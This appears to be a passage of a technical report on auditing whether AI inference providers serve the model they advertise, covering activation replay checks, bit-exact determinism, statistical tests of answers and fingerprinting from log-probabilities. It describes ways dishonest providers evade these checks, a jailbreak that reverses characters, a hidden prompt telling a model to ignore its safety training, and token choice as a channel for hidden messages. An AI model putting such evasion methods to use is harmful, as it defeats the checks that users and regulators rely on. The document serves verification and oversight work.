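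The lab traced the variation mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, split the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce different numbers when more people are using the service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers.

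Chips and software versions also affect the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the program that computes attention and then the type of chip. Batch size and the difference between prefill and decoding had less effect. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its chips, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the activations by 1% to 5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that batch size and the number and version of chips can noticeably change a model's answers, especially those of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps.

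### Recording the activations

Saving every activation would take too much space. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces 4,096 numbers per token, which take up 262 KB for 32 tokens.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early design, lets a user check a provider's model without running the reference model. A platform that connects users with providers trains two small networks on the reference model's activations. The provider uses the first to compress the activations for a prompt into about 4 KB, and the user applies the second to predict a label from the compressed activations. The user can compute the correct label directly from the prompt. Because the platform trained the networks only on the reference model, the prediction should be far from the correct label if the activations come from another model.

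In the first version, the provider could also compute the label, so it could skip the reference model and search for 4 KB of numbers that led to the right prediction. This attack worked 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore made the label depend on a secret that the provider does not know. They set the tolerance so that about 95% of honest requests would pass.

For five reference models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of honest requests and missed at most 2.4% of substitutions. But every substitute had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so these rates may not hold for a quantized or fine-tuned copy of the reference model. Ong and colleagues point out that a provider could obtain secrets by signing up as a customer. To limit this risk, Sun and colleagues change the secret every few hundred prompts and eventually retrain the networks, which takes under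 1.5 hours on one chip.

In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues developed at Prime Intellect, the auditor runs the reference model and compares only the largest activations. Small activations are unreliable because they often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so a tiny rounding difference can change them completely. Ong and colleagues compared activations between two runs at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. Among the 128 largest activations, 99.5% had the same exponent in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

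Storing the 128 values takes 2 bytes each, but their positions would take another 4 bytes each. TOPLOC avoids storing the positions by fitting a polynomial through the points (position, value). In a small example, the three largest activations are at positions 5, 12 and 30 and have the values 7, 4 and 9. The provider looks for a modulus that gives each position a different remainder. With 11, the remainders are 5, 1 and 8, and one polynomial of degree 2 passes through the three points:

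P(x) = 10 + 2x + 3x² (mod 11)

The provider stores only the modulus, 11, and the coefficients 10, 2 and 3. The auditor finds the largest activations in the reference model, divides their positions by 11 and puts the remainders into P. If the positions are again 5, 12 and 30, P gives 7, 4 and 9, which the auditor compares with the reference model's values. If a different model answered, most of the positions will differ and P will give unrelated numbers.

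The real record has 128 coefficients and takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations. The auditor first compares the exponents and, where they agree, takes the difference between the mantissas, which run from 0 to 127 in the 16-bit format that Ong and colleagues used. An answer fails if too many exponents disagree, the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10 or the median exceeds 8. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring honest runs on different chips and with different attention programs, where the mean never exceeded 6.3 or the median 4.

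With these limits, TOPLOC raised no false alarms and caught every substitution among four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It also caught every hidden change to the prompt, including instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement and to avoid the subject of poverty. Ong and colleagues are less confident about detecting 8-bit arithmetic, because the gap between 8-bit and honest 16-bit runs was small. They also warn that a customer might make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

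Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses all the activations instead of selecting the largest. From a shared random seed, the provider and the auditor generate the same matrix P, with k rows and one column for each of the D activations. The provider multiplies its activations a by P, and the auditor does the same with the reference model's activations â:

f = Pa,  f̂ = Pâ,  d = ‖f − f̂‖

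Since f − f̂ = P(a − â), the distance d depends only on the difference between the two sets of activations. The rows of P are random, perpendicular and of length 1, so the projection multiplies the squared distance by k/D on average. Apart from this scaling, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections roughly preserve distances if k is large enough. The auditor can therefore estimate the distance between two sets of 4,096 activations by comparing as few as 8 pairs of projected numbers.

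Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9997 from 2 tokens. A stricter version of AUC, which counts only thresholds with under 1% false alarms, is more useful to an auditor who wants few false alarms. It was 0.985 with 2 tokens and 1.000 with 4.

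A smaller change is to store only the model's cache, the intermediate numbers it keeps for earlier tokens, in 8 bits. To detect this with a strict AUC of 0.9999, Activation-DiFR needed an average of 0.375 bytes per token when the provider and the auditor used the same type of chip. The average can be below one byte because the provider can record only some of the tokens. TOPLOC needed 0.75 bytes per token when Karvonen and colleagues calibrated it in the same way. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 chip and the auditor used a newer H200, Activation-DiFR needed 30 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 54.

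### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

An auditor can also compare the chosen tokens, which requires no record of the activations. This works only if the provider and auditor use the same random numbers for sampling. Many serving programs sample by adding noise to the logits:

sᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ,  where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

As before, zᵢ is a logit and T is the temperature, while uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program picks the token with the highest score s. This method, called Gumbel-max, selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The random numbers come from a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can recompute them, and then only differences in the logits can change the choice.

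Token-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far the provider's token t\* falls short of the reference model's best:

δ = max(sᵢ) − s(t\*)

If both sides choose the same token, δ is 0. Suppose the reference logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the first section, and the noise at T = 1 is 0.20, 1.15 and −0.50. The scores are then 2.20, 2.15 and −0.50, so the reference model picks the first token. If the provider runs a fine-tune that lowers the first logit to 1.9, that token's score falls to 2.10 and the provider returns the second token. The auditor finds δ = 2.20 − 2.15 = 0.05. A rounding error of 0.001 would not have changed the choice, because rounding only does so when the two best scores are almost equal, and δ is then tiny.

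Without the seed, an auditor who saw only the text needed about 3,500 requests for an 80% chance of detecting this fine-tune. With the seed, a little over 2% of requests produce a mismatch, equal to the drop in the first token's probability. If rounding errors are negligible, about 70 requests give an 80% chance of at least one mismatch.

In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, but over 95% also matched for some slightly altered configurations. A single token is therefore weak evidence, so the auditor caps extreme values of δ to limit the effect of outliers, then averages over many tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9993. By the stricter measure, the value was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. Detecting the 8-bit cache took between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens.

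The seed also protects against a provider who adjusts the temperature to disguise a quantized model. A test that takes less compute averages the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the provider's tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until this average was right, the test did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because changing the temperature also changes which tokens are chosen under the given noise.

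For an auditor to re-run ordinary requests, the provider has to accept a seed and disclose its sampling program. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the auditor needs neither. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them used an older chat template, so the result does not show that they had changed the weights. A dishonest provider could also evade this test by running the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

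| Method | What the provider saves | Size | What the checker needs | Smallest change detected in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVIP | Compressed activations for the prompt | About 4 KB per request | Two small networks and a secret | A much smaller model |
| TOPLOC | Polynomial through the 128 largest activations | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Reference model | 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic; a changed system prompt |
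| Activation-DiFR | Random projection of the activations | From under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | Reference model and projection seed | 8-bit cache, within about 16 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing beyond the answer and the seed | None | Reference model, sampling seed and sampling program | 8-bit cache, within 10,000 tokens |

The auditor's main expense is running the reference model once over each answer checked. Karvonen and colleagues note that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so occasional checks are cheap compared with the service itself.

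### Setting the tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by running the reference model on trusted machines with different types and numbers of chips. They pooled the scores and flagged a provider only if its score was worse than 99% of the honest scores. How well this works depends on which runs the auditor accepts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same weights running in a different program, from Hugging Face, had a mean δ of 0.06, while the 4-bit copy had a mean of 0.05, excluding tokens that the sampling settings ruled out. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest pool, but an auditor who must accept both programs will need a wider tolerance.

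Pooling also hid small changes. When the honest pool for this model included runs on both A100 and H200 chips, Token-DiFR's average could not detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. It could detect this increase when the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider. A regulator can therefore make a replay check much more sensitive by requiring the provider to declare its hardware and software.

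There is less evidence that these checks can detect a fine-tune. The main tests of TOPLOC and DiFR covered different models, changed prompts, lower precision and faulty sampling, but not a light fine-tune of the reference model. An edit that removes refusals might barely change the activations on everyday questions. If the change is smaller than the rounding differences between honest runs, a check that tolerates those differences will not detect it.

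### Removing the rounding differences

If honest runs agreed in every bit, the auditor would not need to tolerate any differences. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's design for a service in which others re-run disputed answers, depends on such agreement. According to the paper, a simple equality test can settle a dispute only if all honest runs give identical results, because otherwise a cheat can pass off a discrepancy as noise.

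Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In a language model, this means rewriting normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. The new kernels are slower because they can't split a sum across more of the chip when there are few requests. Cankaya puts the throughput loss at about 20%, but that figure is for matrix multiplication alone. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports one test of a complete service, in which a job took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 61.5% longer.

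Developers of serving programs have since reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program. In 50 trials with varying batches, the normal mode gave up to 18 different answers to the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave the same answer. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which Token-DiFR needs. *LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate tokens with ordinary fast kernels, check them with a fixed procedure and roll back if the two disagree.

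A replay check needs more than batch invariance, because the provider decodes token by token while the auditor uses prefill. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits that the two methods produce for the same text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program, matched in all 384 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in all 384 with one attention program, but in only 3 with another. On Gemma3-4B, none of the four configurations tested matched in more than 192 comparisons, and three matched in 5 or fewer. An auditor who required exact equality there would have accused an honest provider.

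Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to show that neither the batch nor the choice between prefill and decoding affects the logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and so far the program runs only on a single chip. It also does not make different types of chip produce the same logits.

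Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead leaves the fast kernels as they are. If rounding depends on the batch size, an auditor who knows the batch size can reproduce the rounding. In tests with unmodified serving programs, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips stayed the same. Different physical chips of the same type also gave the same results. The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect, so an auditor can replace them with arbitrary text.

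The provider therefore has to record five items:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format in which it serves them
- how it divides the model across chips, for prefill and for decoding
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the last is one whole number per step. If a server mixes prefill and decoding in the same batch, the provider also has to log the length and status of each request.

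With this information, the check becomes pass or fail. The provider can store a cryptographic hash of an answer's last activations, and the auditor recomputes it. A hash works here only because honest runs now match in every bit. Even a small fine-tune, which would pass a tolerance test, should change some bits of the activations and so fail this check. The check is slower than a single pass, because the auditor has to repeat the provider's computation step by step to reproduce the rounding.

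Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. In an attention block of Qwen3 4B, it matched the real chips on all 71 million numbers compared. An auditor could use it to check answers without owning or trusting the provider's chips. For 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic would occupy about three server processors for a day. Imitating the chips' order of addition would probably take at least ten times as much processor time.

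Bit-exact checking fails if a kernel adds numbers in a random order. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for low-precision integer weights, and it affected one of the large models tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking. The emulator does not yet handle chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use many kinds of chips and custom software.

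### Whether the model wrote the text

Matching activations show that the reference model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider can have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the reference model over it once and save the activations. These will match the auditor's, because the auditor also runs the reference model over the finished answer. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Comparing exact activations does not solve the problem either, because rounding does not cause it.

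Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a provider gains little, since it still has to run the full model over every answer. But by their own figures, prefill has three to five times the throughput of decoding, so the provider would still save money. A provider that wants to change what users read, for example to promote a product, might not care about the cost.

To close this gap, the auditor has to check the choice of tokens as well. With a known seed, there is almost always only one token the reference model would have chosen, and text from another model will soon include tokens with a large δ. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods where the stakes are high. The customer or the auditor has to fix the seed before the provider answers, because otherwise the provider could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best. Some freedom in the choice of tokens remains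 wherever the check tolerates differences, and research on detecting weight theft treats this freedom as a possible channel for hidden messages.

### Who can hold the weights

All these checks except SVIP require the auditor to run the reference model. This is no obstacle with open-weight models, and such checks are needed. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some services offering the model were only 61% to 72% similar to Moonshot's own service in how they called outside tools.

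A closed model's weights are its developer's most valuable secret, but the developer can replay its own traffic to help guard against intruders and faults. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had sometimes prevented its models from choosing the most likely token and had gone unnoticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues imitated a sampling bug by picking one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging δ did not reveal the simulated bug, but counting only the rare large values did, with 10,000 tokens. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to run such a check honestly and report the result.

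A regulator could instead keep a copy of the weights in a secured facility and compare its Merkle root with the one from the evaluation. Each copy is another target for thieves, so the developer may prefer to run the auditor's program on its own premises. The auditor must then check that the program runs there and uses the recorded weights. SVIP's users don't need the weights, although the platform that trains its networks does need them. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that the model produced an answer without revealing the weights, but they require far more computation.

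## Testing a deployed model from its text and log-probabilities

A replay check requires records or a seed from the provider. An auditor without either can still send requests as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with the reference model's. Outsiders have tested dozens of commercial endpoints this way because it requires no permission.

Simple comparisons of the text don't detect quantization. The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained, described in the first section, could not distinguish quantized copies from the originals. Benchmark scores also failed to identify the copies. On GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%, so an auditor looking for a drop in quality would have mistaken the original for the quantized copy. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can also blame a low score on that setting. Asking the model for its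 name doesn't work either, so the auditor needs a test that uses the whole distribution of answers.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference model and from the endpoint, and asks whether both samples could have come from one distribution. Counting how often each answer occurs would not work, because hardly any 50-token answer occurs twice. Gao and colleagues therefore use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

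k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. If y and y′ are answers from the reference model P, and q and q′ are answers from the endpoint Q, then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(y, q)]

The auditor compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the result over all prompts. If P and Q are the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0.

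For example, suppose the reference model returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers in each pair match in two positions. Comparing each reference answer with each endpoint answer gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To check whether 3 is surprisingly large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If both samples come from the same distribution, their labels are interchangeable, so the auditor shuffles the labels and computes the MMD again. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, and the other two ways give 0 and −3. The observed value is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no evidence of a difference. Real audits use hundreds of answers and typically 500 to 1,000 random shuffles.

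In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden signal added to their text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then tested the model on a different task, continuing Wikipedia articles. Power was above 50% after one pass through the training data, so this fine-tune had measurably changed the model's answers on a task unrelated to code.

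In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could generate the reference answers themselves. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the reference answers at both precisions. Eleven endpoints failed. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

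Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. By MMD, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Gao and colleagues print three continuations from Perplexity of a text about a book, and all three name the same publisher and year, while the reference model's continuations vary. A low temperature could cause this repetition with unchanged weights, so the failed tests show only that the answers differed, and Perplexity may not have replaced the model. Together AI, which disclosed that it used quantization, passed every test. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together, though Gao and colleagues state that they did not share the work with any of the tested companies before publication.

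### Ranking one answer per prompt

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, which costs money and produces a pattern that a provider could recognise. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among them.

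To rank answers, the auditor needs a single score for each one. At each position, the reference model orders all tokens from most to least probable, and the auditor notes the place of the answer's token. The score is the average logarithm of these places. For example, an answer whose four tokens were in places 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores ln(3)/4 = 0.27. Zhu and colleagues compared five possible scores and found that this one best separated a model from its altered copies.

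The endpoint's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

r = (answers with a lower score + U × answers with an equal score) / 100

Here the auditor counts only the 100 reference answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is as likely to land in one place among the 100 as in any other, so r is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, whether it invites predictable or unusual answers, so the auditor can pool the ranks from many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven n ranks are, where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest:

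ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. The ranks 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38 because all four answers contain less probable tokens than most of the reference model's answers.

Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of an endpoint's answers and averaged each test's power over this range. A test that raises the alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. With 100 requests, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 on 4-bit copies of three small models, and MMD scored 0.21 to 0.63. On 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.05, no better than random alarms. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider had secretly added a system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training.

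When Zhu and colleagues tested commercial endpoints, MMD flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face every time, while the rank test flagged it in only 19% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and misaligned the answers with the reference. After they restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint 21% of the time. Even on their own machines, MMD flagged unchanged copies of Llama and Mistral about 14% of the time when they switched to another type of chip, though they had set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

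### Honest providers also differ

Both tests weaken when the provider substitutes only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with genuine ones, and the power of the MMD test fell to about 5% once the copy supplied one answer in five.

The harder problem is that honest providers rarely serve a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures, and some exclude the least probable tokens. Some prevent repetition by applying penalties that lower the logits of tokens already in the text. Others add a default system prompt. Each of these choices changes the distribution of answers, and providers often document none of them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with one fixed configuration of the reference model will therefore accuse honest providers of serving a different model.

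The null hypothesis has to allow for all acceptable configurations. If C is the set of these configurations, it becomes

H₀: for some c in C, P_served(y | x) = P_ref,c(y | x) for all x

Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used one with two members, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A larger C protects more honest providers but also makes cheating easier, since a substitute has to differ from every configuration in C to be caught. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of statistical power in *API-TAIL*. They adapted the MMD and rank tests to a set of 16 to 18 configurations and tried them on short answers from endpoints that replaced 10% of them. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected the substitution.

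Mei and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt the older tests, so this comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older tests. In the main comparison, for example, MMD had only two answers per prompt. But in a separate check with ten answers per prompt, MMD still had no power, even when the provider replaced a quarter of the answers.

### Counting atypical answers

API-TAIL, released by TokenRhythm in October 2026, distinguishes honest variation from partial substitution by how many answers are affected. A changed temperature or penalty affects every answer in a batch, while a provider who substitutes another model 10% of the time leaves most answers as they were and adds a few that the reference model would be unlikely to write. The auditor first adjusts for the shift that all the answers share, then counts the outliers.

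The endpoint only has to return text. The auditor runs the reference model over each answer, as in a replay check, and gets the probability of every token at a temperature T. The surprisal sₜ of the token at position t is the negative logarithm of its probability. Averaging over all the tokens the model could have chosen at that position gives the expected surprisal Hₜ and its variance σₜ². For an answer of L tokens,

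S = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ),  V = Σₜ σₜ²,  z = S / √V

So z measures, in standard deviations, how much more surprising the answer is than the reference model's typical answer. If the reference model had written the answer at temperature T, z would be roughly normal with mean 0 and would exceed 3 about once in 740 answers.

Suppose a model has the three-token vocabulary from the first section, with logits 2, 1 and 0 at every position. At T = 1, the surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an expected value of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. A 30-token answer should contain the most probable token about 20 times, the next about 7 times and the least probable about 3 times. If it contains them 14, 8 and 8 times, its total surprisal is 11.3 above the expected total. √V is 3.57, so z = 3.2.

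At T = 1.3, the same answer would have z = 2.1, because a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common. If the whole batch looks like this answer, the provider has probably just used a higher temperature. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one at which the z values of all N answers add up to nearly zero:

T̂ = the T that minimises |Σᵣ zᵣ(T)|

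A single odd answer among 200 hardly affects this choice, so its z stays high. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 at the chosen temperature:

K = number of answers with zᵣ(T̂) > 3

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the reference model in every configuration in C, simulates many honest audits of each, and finds the 95th percentile of K for each configuration. The highest of these values is the threshold τ, and an endpoint fails if K > τ. For 200 answers, τ was between 5 and 8 in the four settings that Mei and colleagues tested. A provider who substitutes 10% of the time supplies about 20 foreign answers out of 200. If τ is 7 and no genuine answer exceeds 3, at least 8 of those 20 must exceed 3 for the endpoint to fail.

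Mei and colleagues tested endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. They asked for short answers of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. They treated 26 endpoints as honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. They calculated the power figures from simulated audits, mixing answers from a real substitute with answers they had generated on the claimed model. In the table, the main substitute for Qwen is the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the main substitute for Gemma is a smaller relative, Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

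| Claimed model and answers | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint | Power, 5% substituted | Power, 10% substituted | Power, 25% substituted | Power, 10% substituted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | 0.069 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

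These figures are for 200 requests, except in the last column. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Models from other developers were the easiest substitutes to detect. For instance, nearly every audit detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when it supplied 10% of the answers.

The test rarely detected Qwen3.6-27B when its answers came from the developer's own platform. With long answers, the power was at most 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The table shows the same model from another host, where the power was 0.69 at 10%. The weights should be the same, so the hosts' default settings probably explain the difference. If the developer's platform excludes improbable tokens, for example, few of its answers would be improbable under the newer model. A dishonest provider could try to evade detection in the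 same way by running the substitute at a low temperature, because API-TAIL counts only answers that are too improbable, not those that are too predictable.

The choice of C determines what the test can detect. Mei and colleagues include 8-bit and 4-bit copies in C, so API-TAIL accepts quantization by design. Three Qwen endpoints that ran at 4 bits passed nearly every time. An auditor who has recorded exact weights as the reference would have to remove these copies from C and measure the test's power again. Leaving out configurations can also cause false alarms. Without penalties in C, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

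An alarm also does not prove that the weights are different. One Qwen provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The auditor then has to ask the provider what it has changed. Mei and colleagues did not test fine-tunes of the claimed model. Such fine-tunes may produce few answers that are improbable under the original model.

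API-TAIL also needs the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, the test's power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. So saved answers or partial log-probabilities from an earlier evaluation are not enough, and an outsider cannot use the method to check a closed model.

### Resellers of closed models

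For a closed model, an outside auditor can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference, which makes it possible to test resellers but not the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the paper appeared.

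Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three services, between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the match was unusually poor.

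Zhang and colleagues measured their methods' error rates on three honest endpoints and three that always served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while the MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. False alarms this rare can't explain 11 failures among 24 endpoints. LLMmap may be less accurate on real services, though, because they can use settings and models that are not in its database.

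Some of the matches look wrong. LLMmap identified "GPT-5" at two of the services as GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and a model of that size would have done far worse. The MMD test also found that both endpoints differed from the official one, so something had probably changed, but the substitute was probably not GLM-4-9B. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and saving money on computation would not explain those matches.

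Gemini 2.5 Flash passed LLMmap's identity check at all three services, but there it answered about 37% of questions from US medical licensing exams correctly, compared with 83.8% at Google's endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

Safety tests run through resellers also gave misleading results. One jailbreak disguises harmful requests by reversing their characters. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under this attack and the resold versions scored 0.67 to 0.68. A tester who used a reseller would have underestimated how easily users could misuse the official model.

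### What log-probabilities add

Many providers withhold log-probabilities, but an auditor who can get them no longer has to estimate a distribution from random samples. In the first section's example, one request could replace about 3,500. The auditor again needs a tolerance for rounding, because Cai and colleagues saw an unchanged model's log-probabilities vary slightly between serving programs and chips. They still consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, good enough to reveal quantization or a minor version change.

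If the auditor can get the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, a single one of these lists can identify the model, even without the prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, start from the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies its final activations h by a matrix W:

ℓ = Wh

The list ℓ contains one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, but h has only d numbers. Llama 3 8B, for example, has v = 128,256 and d = 4,096. Whatever the prompt, ℓ is a linear combination of the d columns of W, so it always lies in the same d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space. Within each list, log-probabilities differ from logits by the same amount for every token, and the auditor can remove this difference by subtracting each list's average from its entries.

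If a model has two final activations, a and b, and four tokens with logits 2a, b, 2a + b and 2a − b, then the third logit always equals the sum of the first two, and the fourth equals the first minus the second. The logits of a model with a different W would satisfy different equations. Finlayson and colleagues checked an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that it fitted the subspace of that checkpoint but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

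Services that return only the top few log-probabilities can still reveal the full list if they let users add a bias β to the logits of chosen tokens. The auditor first asks for the unbiased log-probability of the most probable token. Then the auditor adds a large β to a few other tokens, which brings them into the top five, and corrects the result:

log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − β − log p′_top + log p_top

Here p′ are the probabilities with the bias and p are those without it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five log-probabilities per request, one full list takes 25,000 requests. Once the auditor knows the subspace, about 800 requests are enough, because the first d values determine the rest. But several large providers no longer allow this (see the first section). Cai and colleagues found no well-known provider that returned full lists, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

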